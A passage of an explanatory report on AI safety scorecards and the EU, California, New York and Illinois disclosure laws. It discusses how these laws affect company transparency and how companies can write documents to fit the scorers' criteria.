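Companies used to decide for themselves whether to publish most of what the scorecards assess. Laws in the EU and three American states are changing that. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Place | What developers must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Publish a summary of training data. Those with the riskiest models can show compliance through the code of practice, which requires them to give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, penalties from August 2026 |
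| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework that also covers models used inside the company | Since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state | From January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Hire an outside auditor every year to check that the company meets its legal obligations | From 2028 |

The American laws apply mainly to large developers. Once all these companies comply, each will have a safety framework, so scorers will have to tell them apart by comparing what the frameworks contain, as SaferAI already does.

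Companies' promises should become better evidence of what they do, because California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to act "as appropriate" may be almost impossible to break.

Some information will also go to regulators without becoming public. The EU's code only encourages companies to consider publishing the documents they prepare for the AI Office. Stanford's index counts only public information, so a company could tell regulators far more than before and gain no points. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that giving companies credit for disclosing information to regulators could encourage them to do so, but scorers would need regulators to confirm it.

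Scorers rarely have an outsider's finding on whether a company did what it promised. The Illinois audits could provide one, but they would help only if the findings become public.

The laws also make it harder to judge how much the scorecards influence companies. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation to its framework, and Wan and colleagues attribute this to the EU's code, which lists it as a major risk. Meta's better grade in July 2026 could also be due more to legal compliance than to the index.

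### Writing to the criteria

All four projects publish their criteria, which helps companies improve but also lets them write documents to fit the criteria. Bommasani and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

In 2025, for the first time, the Stanford team gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of these examples. This is mostly harmless because the answers contain real information. For example, IBM split its $10 million cost estimate into $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for experiments with the training settings, the final pre-training run and later training. When the goal is disclosure, a company that writes to the criteria is largely doing what the scorers want.

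A more worrying tactic is for a company to choose the model it is most open about as its flagship. This was possible in 2024, when companies picked their own flagship models and the Stanford team couldn't check whether these were their most important ones. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote reports chose their flagships in consultation with the team, which should make this harder.

SaferAI's ratings are the easiest to satisfy with written commitments alone. A company that had never tested a model could in principle score 51%, 17 points more than Anthropic, by copying the strongest commitment its peers have made on each indicator. SaferAI's published suggestions and quotes would help it do this.

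Scorers could guard against this by asking for details that a company can give only if it has done the work, such as the date of its last safety drill or its auditor's findings. California's law may also help, because a large developer that copied all its competitors' promises would have to keep them or risk a fine.
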